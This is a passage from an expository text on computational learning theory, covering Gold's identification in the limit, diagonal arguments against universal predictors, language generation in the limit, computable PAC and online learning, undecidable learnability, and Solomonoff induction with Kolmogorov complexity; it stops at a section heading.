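Mark Gold defined *identification in the limit* in 1967. The learner receives pairs (x, f(x)) from an unknown function f, one at a time, in any order that eventually includes every input. After each pair, it guesses a program for f. It identifies f in the limit if its guess eventually stops changing and is a correct program for f. It identifies a class of functions if it does this for every function in the class and every such order of the data.

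A simple method called *learning by enumeration* works whenever a program can list the functions in the class as programs that always halt. The learner guesses the first function on the list that agrees with all the data so far. Suppose the target is 50th on the list. The learner drops any earlier function that differs from the target once the data include an input where the two differ, so it changes its guess at most 49 times.

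For example, take all binary sequences that repeat a fixed pattern, listed by the length of the pattern: 0, 1, 01, 10, 001 and so on. The source emits 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. The learner guesses "0 repeated" after the first two digits, then switches to "001 repeated" after the third and keeps that guess. If the source does repeat 001, the learner has been right since the third digit. But however many digits have arrived, the list also contains a longer pattern that begins with those digits and then departs from 001 repeated, so the learner can never determine that its guess is final.

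Identification in the limit therefore allows any finite number of mistakes and puts no bound on when the last one occurs. But it is stricter than PAC learning in one respect, because the final guess has to be right on every input, including rare ones.

### A sequence that defeats any given predictor

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to build a formal logic of induction, with a rule for how strongly evidence supports a prediction. In 1963 Hilary Putnam argued that no such rule could be computable and also eventually pick up every computable pattern, though both are reasonable requirements. Sterkenburg gives a short version of Putnam's somewhat involved proof.

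Let p be any program that reads the digits so far and always finishes with a probability for the next digit. Construct a sequence as follows:

1. Run p on the empty sequence, and emit whichever digit p considers less likely (0 if they are equally likely).
2. Run p on the sequence so far, and again emit the less likely digit.
3. Repeat step 2 forever.

The sequence is computable because the recipe is the program for p with a few extra lines. But p gives each digit in the sequence a probability of at most 1/2, so its predictions never converge to the truth and it loses at least one bit per digit. A predictor that follows the recipe predicts every digit with certainty and has zero loss, so p's regret against it grows without limit.

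The defeating sequence can be simple. Suppose p predicts whichever digit has been more common so far, and 1 when the counts are equal. The recipe then produces 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and p is wrong every time.

*On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) uses the recipe to show that general predictors must be complex. The program for the sequence that defeats a predictor p is longer than p only by a constant, so a predictor with a short program fails on some sequence with a short program. A predictor that can learn every computable sequence of Kolmogorov complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of about n or more. A simple predictor can still do well on particular complex sequences. For example, one that always predicts 0 will eventually be right about a long random string followed by zeros. Making predictions at random does not prevent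 failure, because the recipe can estimate the predictor's probabilities and choose the less likely digit. More computing time does not help either, because reversing a prediction takes hardly any longer than making it.

Legg and colleagues also prove that, for any consistent formal system of mathematics, there is some n beyond which no particular predictor can be proved to learn every sequence of complexity up to n. If such a proof existed, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one, then print the predictor. That program needs only enough bits to describe the formal system and n, but the predictor has a complexity of at least about n, so for large n the program would be too short to print it. They estimate that the threshold is on the order of 1,000 for reasonable formal systems, and conclude that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly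 experimental. That conclusion goes a little far, because the theorem rules out proofs of only one very strong property, eventual perfection on every sequence up to a given complexity. Weaker guarantees, such as the bound of −log₂ w on a Bayesian learner's regret, have short proofs whatever the size of the class.

### No program identifies every computable function

Gold proved a similar theorem for identification. No single algorithm can identify in the limit every *total computable* function (one whose program halts on every input), even if the functions only take the values 0 and 1.

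Suppose some learning program M could do it. We can build a function f that defeats M by choosing its values in order, f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on:

1. Feed M the value 0 again and again. After each value, take M's current guess, which is a program, and start running it on the next input. Run all these guesses in parallel, so that one that never halts does not hold up the others.
2. Wait until one of the guesses outputs 0 for the input it was given. This must happen, because the function that is always 0 is total and computable, so M eventually guesses a correct program for it.
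3. Return to the point at which M made that guess, and set the next value of f to 1 instead of 0. The guess was therefore wrong about f.
4. Go back to feeding zeros from there. The values so far followed by zeros forever are again a total computable function, so the next wait will end too.

Every wait ends, so f is total and computable. But M's guess about f is wrong infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption that M identifies f.

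Learning by enumeration fails for the class of all total computable functions because no program can list exactly those functions. If f₁, f₂, … were such a list, the function g(x) = fₓ(x) + 1 would be total and computable but would differ from every function on it. A program can easily list all programs, but many of them never halt on some inputs, and a learner that tests one of these against the data may run forever. The obstacle is computational. If an oracle listed the programs that halt on every input, learning by enumeration could identify every total computable function from the same data.

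### What a time limit changes

The waiting problem disappears if the learner knows roughly how long the target takes to run. Papazov and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, prove that an algorithm can identify every function computable within a known kind of time limit, such as polynomial time. The learner does not need to know the exact polynomial. It can test pairs of a program and a constant c, where c sets the time allowed on inputs of each length. It rejects a pair if the program gives a wrong answer or runs out of time. Because every test ends, the learner can again find the target by enumeration.

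This does not contradict Gold's theorem. Every total computable function can be computed within some computable time limit, but no single computable family of limits covers all these functions.

The method is too slow to be practical. Papazov and Flammarion point out that the number of Turing machines with n states grows faster than exponentially. If the tape has two symbols and the head can move left, move right or stay, there are 30¹⁰ possible rule tables for five states (about 590 trillion) and 60²⁰ for ten states (about 4 × 10³⁵).

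They also consider a learner that gets, with each example, a rough upper limit on how long the computation took. With this information, an algorithm can identify every computable function, including those that are undefined on some inputs. A robot could get such a limit by timing the answers of a machine it cannot look inside. A student watching a teacher work through a problem on a blackboard has more information, because the student sees each written step. Papazov and Flammarion argue that real learners rarely see only answers, and they mention the worked reasoning used to train language models. They also prove that, even with the written steps and well-chosen examples, no polynomial in the size of the target program bounds the amount of data a learner needs for functions computable in time proportional to the length of the input.

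### Languages from positive examples

Gold was originally interested in how children learn to speak. A child hears many correct sentences but gets little systematic information about which sentences are incorrect. In Gold's model, a *language* is a set of strings. The learner sees the strings of an unknown language in any order, each appearing eventually, and has to settle on the right language from a known list of candidates. It never sees an example labelled as outside the language.

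Under these conditions, even a learner with unlimited computing power can fail. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) proves this using sets of integers as languages. A simplified version of the proof needs only the set of all integers and, for each k, the set of integers from −k upwards as candidates.

An adversary first shows 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until the learner guesses "0 upwards". If the learner never does, it has failed on the set of integers from 0 upwards. Once it does, the adversary shows −1 and continues upwards from where it left off until the learner guesses "−1 upwards", then shows −2, and so on. If every stage ends, the adversary has shown every integer, so the right answer was "all integers". But the learner guessed wrong at every stage, so it never settled on that answer.

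Learning by enumeration fails because positive examples cannot refute a candidate that is too large. If "all integers" comes before "0 upwards" on the list, a learner that sees only non-negative numbers will stay with "all integers" forever. Negative examples would solve the problem, since a single number labelled as outside the language would refute "all integers".

In 1980 Dana Angluin showed that a list is identifiable exactly when each language L on it has a finite set of examples, called a *tell-tale*, such that no language on the list both contains the tell-tale and is a proper subset of L. Once the learner has seen the tell-tale, it can guess L without the risk that the true language is a proper subset of L. If the learner is a program, it must also be able to list the tell-tale's members. The set of all integers has no tell-tale on the list above, because any finite set of integers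 has a smallest member −k, and "−k upwards" contains that finite set but not all the integers. If we remove "all integers" from the list, the learner can identify the remaining languages by guessing the set that starts at the smallest number seen so far.

Every finite list of languages passes Angluin's test. The family of regular languages (those that a machine with a fixed finite memory can recognise) fails it, and so do larger families that contain it, such as the context-free languages often used to describe grammar.

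### Generating instead of identifying

Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked what happens if the learner only has to produce new strings from the language, not name it. This is trivial for the integer sets, because the learner can output a number larger than any it has seen and be right whichever set is the true one.

"Language Generation in the Limit" proves that a single algorithm works for every countable list of infinite languages. Given a growing set of examples from an unknown language in the list, the algorithm eventually produces only new strings that belong to that language, without being told whether any of its outputs are correct.

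Suppose the list is L₁, L₂, L₃, … and the true language is L_z. At each step, call a language *critical* if it contains all the examples so far and is a subset of every earlier language on the list that also contains them. At step t, the learner finds the last critical language among the first t and outputs a new string from it.

This works because every language before L_z that does not contain all of L_z lacks some string that the adversary must eventually show. After a finite time, the examples have ruled out all of these languages, and L_z is critical from then on. Any critical language later in the list must be a subset of L_z. So once t is also at least z, the last critical language is L_z or a subset of it, and every string the learner takes from it is valid. As before, the learner never finds out that it has reached this point.

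The rule requires checking whether one infinite set contains another, which a program cannot do in general. Kleinberg and Mullainathan avoid this by comparing longer and longer finite portions of the languages, so the learner only needs to check whether a given string is in a given language.

The restriction to a countable list is essential. *On Union-Closedness of Language Generation* (2025) proves that no algorithm, even a randomised one, can generate from the class of all infinite sets of whole numbers. For a deterministic algorithm, a short diagonal argument is enough. After each output, the adversary shows a number larger than any that it or the algorithm has produced so far. The target is the set of all numbers the adversary shows, and the algorithm never outputs one of them before it is shown.

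### What valid generation gives up

To avoid errors, the algorithm keeps moving to smaller languages, and it may end up using only a vanishingly small part of the true one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare its early errors to hallucination in language models and its later narrowness to *mode collapse*, in which a generative model produces only a few kinds of output.

Later work measured how much of the language a generator can cover. The measure is the fraction of the first n strings, ranked for instance by importance, that the generator eventually produces as n grows. The first general guarantee was one eighth, according to *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026), and the best possible is one half. Kleinberg and Wei (2026) explain in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* that even a generator that knows the target cannot guarantee more, because the adversary can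 show strings before the generator produces them, and strings already shown do not count as new.

A generator might cover half of a language on average while almost never producing anything on certain topics. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) shows that, for some countable lists of languages, every generator that eventually stops making errors must leave arbitrarily large regions almost empty. Kleinberg and Wei work out the best coverage that a generator can guarantee in every large region. If the strings lie along a line, one generator achieves the best possible value for every target at once. If they lie in a space of two or more dimensions, as in the numerical representations that language models use, this can be impossible, because a generator that does as well as possible on one target may have to do worse on another. Its designer must then decide which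 targets matter more.

Tolerating some errors forever makes more collections learnable. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, allow the generator to make infinitely many errors, as long as they make up no more than a fixed fraction of its steps. Even if that fraction is zero in the long run, as when errors become ever rarer but never stop, the generator can generate from some uncountable collections that it otherwise could not. Each increase in the permitted rate adds more collections. But a generator that repeats a few correct strings many times can have a low error rate even if most of the different strings it produces are wrong.

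Memory matters more for coverage than for validity. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues, 2026) studies a generator that sees only the current example and outputs an infinite set of strings instead of a single one. It can still become valid for every countable list of candidate languages, as long as no example recurs infinitely often, but its coverage is much worse. With five candidates, the best general guarantee is that it will keep returning to sets that cover a sixth of the target, and with eleven this falls to 1/252. Remembering a fixed number of recent examples does not improve the guarantee, because an adversary can fill the memory with uninformative ones. Letting the generator choose which examples to keep does improve it, to 1/35 with eleven candidates and three stored examples.

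Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest that their theorem shows why generating language is tractable, since generation does not fundamentally need statistical regularities. The theorem does show that generation is logically easier than identification, but it is a weak explanation of why language models work, because it sets no limit on the number of examples a generator may need. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, find that this number is infeasible even for regular and context-free languages. Language models also depend heavily on the statistical regularities in real text.

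### PAC learners that must be programs

The theorem that a finite VC dimension makes a class PAC learnable allows the learner to be any mathematical function from samples to hypotheses. Sushant Agarwal and colleagues asked in 2020 what happens if the learner has to be a program that always halts. The answer depends on whether some hypothesis in the class is guaranteed to fit the data.

One hypothesis class built from the halting problem takes programs as inputs. For each number t, the hypothesis hₜ labels a program 1 if it halts within t steps and 0 otherwise. Each hₜ is easy to compute. The class has VC dimension one, because no hypothesis can label the slower of two programs 1 and the faster one 0.

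If some hₜ is guaranteed to fit the data, a program can learn the class. It runs each example labelled 1 until that example halts, records the longest running time T, and outputs h_T. In the agnostic setting, where labels may be wrong, an example labelled 1 might never halt, so this learner might run forever.

No other program can do the job either. Suppose one could, from m examples, come within ten percentage points of the best hypothesis at least nine times in ten. Then we could write 2m programs that each simulate this learner on every possible labelled sample of m examples drawn from the 2m programs. (By Kleene's recursion theorem, programs can refer to their own text.) Each sample contains at most half of the programs, so by the no-free-lunch count the learner does badly on some labelling of all 2m, and the simulation finds one. Each program then halts if its own label is 1 and loops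 forever if it is 0. Once all the programs labelled 1 have halted, some hₜ fits this labelling perfectly, but the learner does badly on it, which contradicts the assumption.

Work by Sterkenburg in 2022 and by Valentino Delle Rose and colleagues in 2023 led to an exact condition for agnostic learning, which is that the class has a finite *effective VC dimension*. This is the smallest k for which a program can take any k + 1 inputs and name a labelling of them that no hypothesis in the class produces. For straight lines it is three, since a program can find such a labelling for any four points (given as exact fractions). For the halting class it is infinite. Any two programs have a labelling that no hypothesis produces, but no program can always find one, even for larger groups.

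A program can PAC learn a class agnostically exactly when the class's effective VC dimension is finite. This condition is necessary by the argument just given, since a program can simulate a working learner to find a labelling on which it does badly, and no hypothesis in the class can produce that labelling. The condition is sufficient because the program that outputs impossible labellings defines a larger class, the functions that avoid those labellings, and a learner can search this class instead. That learner may output a hypothesis outside the original class. Delle Rose and colleagues showed that if the hypothesis must belong to the original class, some classes are learnable only with a number of examples that no computable function bounds.

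### Online learners that must be programs

In *online learning*, the learner predicts the label of each input as it arrives and then sees the correct label. The inputs need not come from a probability distribution, and the aim is to make few mistakes. The *Littlestone dimension* of a hypothesis class is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on even the best learner while keeping the correct labels consistent with some hypothesis in the class.

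Requiring the learner to be a program makes little difference when this number is finite. Kalociński and Steifer (2025) report in *Computable universal online learning* that if a program can list such a class, some program can also learn it with a fixed limit on its mistakes. They study a weaker goal, in which the learner must make only finitely many mistakes on each sequence, but the number need not be limited in advance. The opponent may also keep changing the true hypothesis, as long as its answers so far fit at least one hypothesis in the class.

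Letting the opponent change its choice of function makes a difference. Consider the functions on the whole numbers that have the value 1 at finitely many places and 0 everywhere else. If the opponent must choose one at the start, a learner can list them all and work through the list until it reaches the right one. If the opponent can change its choice as it goes, it can make the learner wrong every time, because every finite record of answers fits one of these functions.

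Kalociński and Steifer prove that some classes are learnable in this sense by a mathematical function but not by any program, even though a program can list their members. The halting class is again an example. The opponent can go through all programs in order and say truthfully whether each one ever halts. Every finite record of its answers fits hₜ for a large enough t. A learner that need not be a program could add the true halting function to its list and use enumeration. But if a program made only finitely many mistakes on this sequence, that program and a finite table of corrections would solve the halting problem.

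In this setting, a program can agnostically learn a class exactly when some program can list a set of computable functions that includes every function the opponent could end up following. The halting class does not meet this condition because one of those functions is not computable.

### Learnable, but too slow

Many classes pass all these tests but still cannot be learned in practice. Valiant's definition of PAC learning limits both running time and the number of examples, and Servedio describes the field's central question as which functions a computationally efficient algorithm can learn.

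Cryptography provides the clearest cases in which a learner has enough data but finding the answer takes too long. Take a cipher-like function with a secret key of 128 bits that turns each input into a single bit. There are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, so by the finite-class bound about 9,330 examples are enough for an error of at most 1 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. The learner only has to find a key that fits them, but trying every key at a billion a second would take about 10²² years. If the function is *pseudorandom*, meaning that no fast algorithm can distinguish it from a random one, then no fast learner can predict new outputs noticeably better than a coin toss.

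Servedio distinguishes this kind of hardness from a milder one that depends on the form in which the learner must write its hypothesis. A standard example is a rule that is true when all the conditions in at least one of three lists hold. Finding such a rule that fits the data is hard under an assumption similar to P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some puzzles are much harder to solve than to check. But a fast algorithm can learn the same functions if it may write its hypothesis in another form. Changing the form does not make a pseudorandom function easier to learn, because predicting its values is itself hard. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved the first results of this stronger kind, for logical formulas and finite automata, assuming that problems such as factoring large numbers are hard.

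Unlike Gold's theorem, these results rest on unproved assumptions, and a faster factoring algorithm would undermine some of them. But they apply to ordinary classes and finite inputs, about which diagonal arguments show little. They also concern the functions in a class that are hardest to learn. Some small formulas are as unpredictable as a cipher, but the formulas that describe a natural process may be easier to predict.

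### When the axioms do not settle the question

There is no general algorithm for deciding whether a class is learnable. Cipriani, Delle Rose and colleagues (2025), in *On statistical learning of graphs*, show this for classes made by relabelling the points of an infinite network. Given a program that describes the network, deciding whether the class is learnable is as hard as deciding whether a program halts on only finitely many inputs, which no algorithm can do in general. The question still has a definite answer for each network.

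"Learnability can be undecidable", a 2019 paper by Shai Ben-David and colleagues, gives a learning problem for which the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove that a learner exists.

In this problem, an unknown distribution puts all its probability on finitely many points between 0 and 1. The learner sees a sample and must name a finite set of points that holds at least two thirds of the probability. It must succeed at least two times in three, using the same sample size for every distribution.

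The corresponding problem for whole numbers from 0 upwards is easy. The learner names every number from 0 to the largest in the sample. This fails only if more than a third of the probability lies above that number. With m examples, the chance of that is at most (2/3)ᵐ. Three examples are enough, since (2/3)³ is about 0.30.

The method does not work for the points between 0 and 1, because infinitely many of them lie below any positive number. Whether another method works depends on how many real numbers there are. The *continuum hypothesis* holds that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. If it is true, a learner exists. But the standard axioms are also consistent with there being so many infinite sizes in between that no learner exists. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen had shown much earlier that the hypothesis can be neither proved nor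 disproved from these axioms.

The problem is very artificial. It allows a learner to be any function on exact real numbers, including functions that no program could compute. On a computer, which stores numbers to finitely many digits, the possible points can be numbered, and the whole-number method solves the problem. The result still rules out a quantity like the VC dimension that would settle learnability for every kind of learning problem, because such a quantity depends only on how a class behaves on finite sets of points, and the size of the continuum does not affect that behavior. For ordinary yes-or-no classification, the VC dimension still decides whether a class is PAC learnable.

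## A prior over all programs

No program can list exactly the functions whose programs always halt, so learning by enumeration cannot cover all computable patterns. In 1964, Solomonoff proposed admitting every program as a hypothesis, including those that get stuck, and having a Bayesian learner weigh them all at once. By Putnam's argument, the resulting predictor cannot be computable, but its performance is guaranteed relative to every computable predictor.

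### Random bits on a universal machine

The construction uses a *monotone machine*, a Turing machine that reads its input bits from left to right and writes output bits as it goes, never erasing any. It may keep writing forever or stop writing at some point.

Suppose a fair coin determines every input bit, and let M(x) be the probability that the output begins with the string x. Take a small made-up machine with three rules:

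- If the input begins with 0, the machine copies the rest of the input to the output.
- If it begins with 10, the machine prints 1 forever.
- If it begins with 11, the machine prints a single 1 and then falls silent.

An output that begins with 1 can come from an input beginning with 01, 10 or 11. Each of these has probability 1/4, so M(1) = 3/4. In general, M(x) is the sum of 2^(−length) over all *minimal* inputs for x, meaning those that produce x but would not if we removed their last bit.

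We can also describe this machine as a Bayesian mixture of three hypotheses: a fair coin with weight 1/2, "1 forever" with weight 1/4, and "a single 1, then nothing" with weight 1/4. The first input bits determine the hypothesis, and later bits supply any randomness it uses.

Solomonoff's M comes from a *universal* monotone machine, which reads a description of any other monotone machine and then simulates that machine on the remaining input. The universal machine must be able to detect where the description ends. One way to ensure this is to write the description 10110 as 111 0 101 10110. The three 1s followed by a 0 indicate that the next three bits give the length of the description, which here is 101, or five. The whole code has 12 bits, so coin tosses produce it with probability 2⁻¹², and it adds that much to the weight of the machine it describes.

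Lang, in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, uses this construction to prove that M is exactly a weighted mixture,

M(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x),

where ν(x) is the probability that a particular machine, fed random bits, produces output beginning with x. The weight w(ν) is the probability that the coin tosses begin with a code for a machine with that output distribution. The sum includes deterministic sequences such as the digits of π, and also random processes such as a biased coin.

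### Why some probability goes missing

For the made-up machine, M(11) = 3/8 and M(10) = 1/8. These add up to 1/2, although M(1) = 3/4. The missing 1/4 is the probability that the machine prints a 1 and then nothing more. An assignment is a *measure* if the probabilities of x0 and x1 always add up to the probability of x, and a *semimeasure* if they may add up to less.

No program can identify all the machines that can stop producing output, so we cannot simply leave them out. A computable measure cannot replace M either. A measure P *dominates* a measure Q if P(x) is at least some positive constant times Q(x) for every string x, where the constant may depend on Q but not on x. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, gives a short proof that no computable measure dominates every computable measure. Take any computable measure P and consider the strings 1, 01, 001, 0001 and so on. No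 sequence begins with two of them, so their probabilities under P add up to at most 1 and must shrink towards zero. A program can therefore find a string with probability below 1/2, then a later one below 1/8, and in general a j-th string with probability below 2⁻ʲ/j. Now let Q give the j-th of these strings probability 2⁻ʲ. Q is computable, but P gives the j-th string less than 1/j of the probability that Q does, so no positive constant works for every j and P does not dominate Q.

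Semimeasures avoid this problem. A program can list all monotone machines, including those that may output only finitely many symbols, just as it can list all programs but not exactly those that always halt. The output distributions of these machines are exactly the lower semicomputable semimeasures. Their mixture M is also a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so it belongs to that class.

The meaning of the missing probability is less clear. Lang compares it to the chance that the universe ends. Sterkenburg objects that the data could encode such an ending like any other event, and regards semimeasures mainly as a formal necessity. Sterkenburg also asks why one should not mix only the computable measures, since M's predictions are not computable anyway. That mixture has no missing probability and also converges on every computable source. But unlike M, it is not lower semicomputable, meaning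 that it cannot be computably approximated from below. Any lower semicomputable measure is computable, and no computable measure can dominate all the computable measures, as this mixture does.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Choose one universal machine and consider all the programs that make it print a string x and then halt. The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the number of bits in the shortest of them. The programs must be self-delimiting, like the codes above, so that the machine can detect where each one ends. A string of a thousand 9s has low complexity because a short loop prints it, but nearly all strings of a thousand decimal digits have a complexity of about 3,322 bits or more.

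The definition also applies to whole numbers. The number 982,093 has 20 binary digits, and a self-delimiting code for it takes 31 bits, plus a constant for the program that decodes it. The number 2^(2^20) has more than a million binary digits, but a very short program can compute it. K therefore rises and falls erratically as numbers grow. The *conditional* complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input.

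The choice of machine changes K by at most a constant, but that constant can matter a great deal for a particular string. No program can compute K.

A program that prints a string beginning with x contributes 2^(−length) to M(x), so M(x) is at least 2^(−K(x)), up to a constant factor. M(x) can exceed 2^(−length) of the shortest program by more than any constant factor, even when programs for x are not required to halt, as *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out. This is possible because many longer programs can together outweigh the shortest one. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* describes M(x) and 2^(−K(x)) as approximately equal on the grounds that the shortest program dominates the sum, which is too strong as a general statement. The two do agree up to a constant factor on any set of strings that a program can list, provided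 no string in the set is the beginning of another.

Most presentations give each hypothesis ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the complexity of its position in a computable list of semimeasures. Lang shows that the resulting mixture agrees with the coin-toss version up to a constant factor, although the weights may differ greatly. Different weights can produce the same predictions. If hypothesis C is an even mixture of A and B, a learner that gives A, B and C a third each makes the same predictions as one that gives A and B a half each and leaves out C.

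### Dominance and the error bounds

All the main guarantees follow from dominance, the property that M(x) ≥ w(ν)ν(x) for every string x. It holds because M(x) is a weighted sum that includes the term w(ν)ν(x). As with the learner that had two hypotheses, M's regret against ν is therefore at most −log₂ w(ν) bits on every sequence. With the complexity-based weights, this bound is K(ν) bits, and it now applies to every computable predictor ν. On a million digits, M's average loss is at most 0.001 bits per digit higher than that of a predictor of complexity 1,000, even if a malicious opponent chooses the digits.

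If a deterministic program generates the data, the rival that runs this program loses nothing, so M's total loss is at most the program's complexity. M loses at least one bit each time it gives the correct next digit a probability of 1/2 or less. If the program's complexity is 1,000 bits, this can happen at most 1,000 times.

Random sources require an average, because even a predictor that knows the source loses bits. Suppose the data come from a computable measure μ. The regret against μ averages at most K(μ) bits, and this average can be split into a contribution from each step. Each contribution is at least as large as the squared differences between M's probabilities and the true ones. (This step needs logarithms to base e, which brings in a factor of ln 2.) Adding up the steps gives the bound that Solomonoff published in 1978:

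expected total of Σ (M's probability − true probability)² ≤ K(μ) ln 2, plus a constant,

where the inner sum covers both possible next digits. For a source of complexity 100, the total is at most about 69, leaving aside the constant. M can therefore be off by 0.1 or more about either digit at no more than about 6,900 steps on average. Because the total is finite, the errors tend to zero with probability 1.

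*New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* compares how many wrong guesses M and a predictor that knows the source make when each must name the next digit. Leike and Hutter state that if the informed predictor makes E errors, M makes at most E plus a term of order √E. On a million tosses of a fair coin, the informed predictor makes about 500,000 errors, and the bound on M's excess is of the order of several hundred, multiplied by a factor that depends on the source.

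Convergence with probability 1 allows exceptions, as long as their total probability is zero. Hutter and Andrej Muchnik showed that M can fail to converge on certain sequences that pass every algorithmic test for fair coin tosses. Saarinen (2025) discusses this result in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* and extends it to other sources. The regret bound holds for every sequence, including the exceptions.

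M can predict well even if the source is not computable. A coin might land heads with a probability whose digits no program can produce, so no hypothesis in the mixture is exactly right. But a simple computable rule, due to Laplace, estimates the probability of heads as (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2). M's total loss exceeds this rule's by at most a constant number of bits, so M learns the coin's bias too. In general, M predicts a source well whenever some computable predictor does.

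The length of a rival predictor's code can greatly overstate its advantage over M, since adding ten million bits of irrelevant text to the code would not improve its predictions. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a sharper bound, in which M's regret depends only on the information that the rival's code shares with the data, which is roughly how much of the answer the rival contained at the start.

The universal prior is often presented as a formal version of Occam's razor. Rathmanner and Hutter note that the coin tosses treat all inputs of a given length equally, yet short programs end up with more weight because any bits may follow them. They regard this as a fundamental justification of the razor. Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity plays any role here. Replacing the fair coin with any other computable distribution that gives no single infinite sequence positive probability leads to the same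 class of universal mixtures, although code length no longer corresponds to weight in the same way. Sterkenburg is right that the proof of convergence uses only dominance, but the size of the bound still depends on the weights, and weights that add up to at most 1 over infinitely many hypotheses must become small for nearly all of them. Simplicity relative to the chosen machine determines which sources M learns quickly.

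### After n ones

Suppose the first n digits of a sequence are all ones. One hypothesis is that the ones go on forever, and another is that only zeros follow these n ones. A program for the second hypothesis needs a description of n and a short routine that prints the digits, so its length is K(n) plus a constant. M therefore assigns a probability of at least 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor, to the string of n ones followed by a zero.

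It cannot give much more. Any program that prints n ones and then a zero also determines n, because one can count the ones before the first zero, so no such program is much shorter than K(n). None of these strings is the beginning of another, and a program can list them, so in this case the shortest program does give M's value up to a constant. M also gives n ones in a row at least a fixed positive probability for every n, because "1 forever" has a short program. Dividing one probability by the other gives

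M(0 after n ones) ≈ 2^(−K(n)),

up to constant factors. The predicted chance of a change therefore does not fall steadily as ones accumulate, but rises whenever n has a short description. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example that M considers a zero more likely after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093. The contrast grows with the size of the numbers. Near 2^(2^20), most numbers need about a million bits to describe, while 2^(2^20) itself needs very few, so a change there is about 2^1,000,000 times as likely as at a typical neighbour.

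This looks odd, but Rathmanner and Hutter defend it. They argue that simple numbers are more common in the world than complex ones, for instance on the internet, so a change at a simple number is somewhat more plausible. They also point out that people rarely know exactly how many observations they have made, and averaging over the possible counts smooths out the peaks. The first defence is reasonable for artificial systems, where trial periods end after 30 days and counters overflow at powers of two, but it is weaker for ravens.

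The peaks must be small or rare because the values of 2^(−K(n)) over all n add up to at most 1. If the ones never stop, the probabilities M gives to a zero at each step have a finite sum. If the ones stop after n digits, M loses about K(n) bits on the first zero. For n = 982,093, this loss is at most 31 bits plus a constant, and M loses very little on the digits before it.

The bound therefore limits the total loss but not when it occurs. For a source of complexity 1,000, the predictor may incur most of the permitted loss in the first few thousand digits, or the source may behave like a much simpler one for a trillion digits and then change. A long record of accurate predictions therefore does not rule out substantial further loss. Learning by imitation has a related weakness, because a hypothesis can match a person's behaviour up to some simply described moment and then depart from it.

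Rathmanner and Hutter also bound the errors still to come after n observations by K(μ|x) + K(n) bits, up to constants, where x is the data so far. Suppose a source repeats one image of complexity 1,000,000. The original bound allows about a million bits of loss, but once the image has appeared in the data, a short program can copy it from there, so the new bound is small. If the source will later switch to a different complex image, the data so far do not help to describe that second image, so K(μ|x) remains large. The learner cannot calculate the bound to tell these cases apart, because it depends on the unknown source.

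### Confidence that a pattern will never break

Some standard methods can learn to predict that the next digit will be a one, but not that all future digits will be ones. If a learner starts with a uniform prior over a coin's bias and sees only heads, Laplace's rule soon makes it confident that the next toss will be heads. But after n heads, its probability that the next k tosses are all heads is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1), which tends to zero as k grows. In Rathmanner and Hutter's example of the same problem, after seeing 1,000 ravens, all black, from a population of a million, the learner gives a probability of only about 0.1 per cent that the whole population is black.

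M gives "1 forever" a positive prior weight, and its posterior probability for this hypothesis tends to 1, but extremely slowly. After t ones, every hypothesis in which the ones stop at some later n still fits the data. The most probable of these is roughly the one whose n has the shortest description. Let m(t) be the smallest K(n) over all n ≥ t. Leike and Hutter show that the posterior probability of "1 forever" falls short of 1 by at least 2^(−m(t)), up to a constant factor.

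The function m(t) tends to infinity, but more slowly than any computable function that does so. Suppose instead that some computable function f tended to infinity and always stayed below m. For any k, a program could search for the first t at which f(t) exceeds k. The complexity of that t would be at least m(t), which is greater than k. But the program needs only about log₂ k bits, enough to describe k, so the complexity of t would be less than k for large k, a contradiction.

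The longest-running six-state Turing machine that halts has a rule table that takes fewer than 70 bits to write down, but no physical computer could run it to the end. "Ones for as long as this machine runs, then zeros" is therefore a hypothesis of fewer than 70 bits, plus a constant, and no feasible amount of data can refute it. Until it is refuted, the probability M assigns to "1 forever" being false cannot fall below about 2⁻⁷⁰, or one in 10²¹, times a constant factor.

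A doubt that small hardly affects log loss, and the chance of a change at the next digit is usually far smaller. The doubt matters if someone wants a guarantee that an event will never happen, because no computable rule can take any chosen confidence level and give a deadline by which M's confidence will have reached it.

Seeing more instances of a pattern can even reduce confidence in it. Leike and Hutter illustrate this with a prior that gives weight 1/2 to an endless series of things that are neither black nor ravens, 1/4 to an endless series of black ravens, and almost 1/4 to one black raven followed by non-black ravens forever. At the start, the probability that all ravens are black is about 75 per cent. Seeing a black raven rules out the first hypothesis and lowers that probability to about 50 per cent.

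Leike and Hutter prove that M's confidence in the generalisation also falls infinitely often on every computable sequence without a non-black raven. This happens because M assigns some probability to programs that stop producing output. Those programs never print a non-black raven, so they count in favour of the generalisation, and each new observation eliminates some of them. If M's predictions are rescaled to always add up to 1, confidence falls only finitely often on such a sequence. Leike and Hutter conclude that Solomonoff's theory is not at fault and that the principle that instances always confirm a generalisation is wrong. Their three-hypothesis example supports this, because any Bayesian learner with that prior should lower its confidence.

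### Three frames of a falling apple

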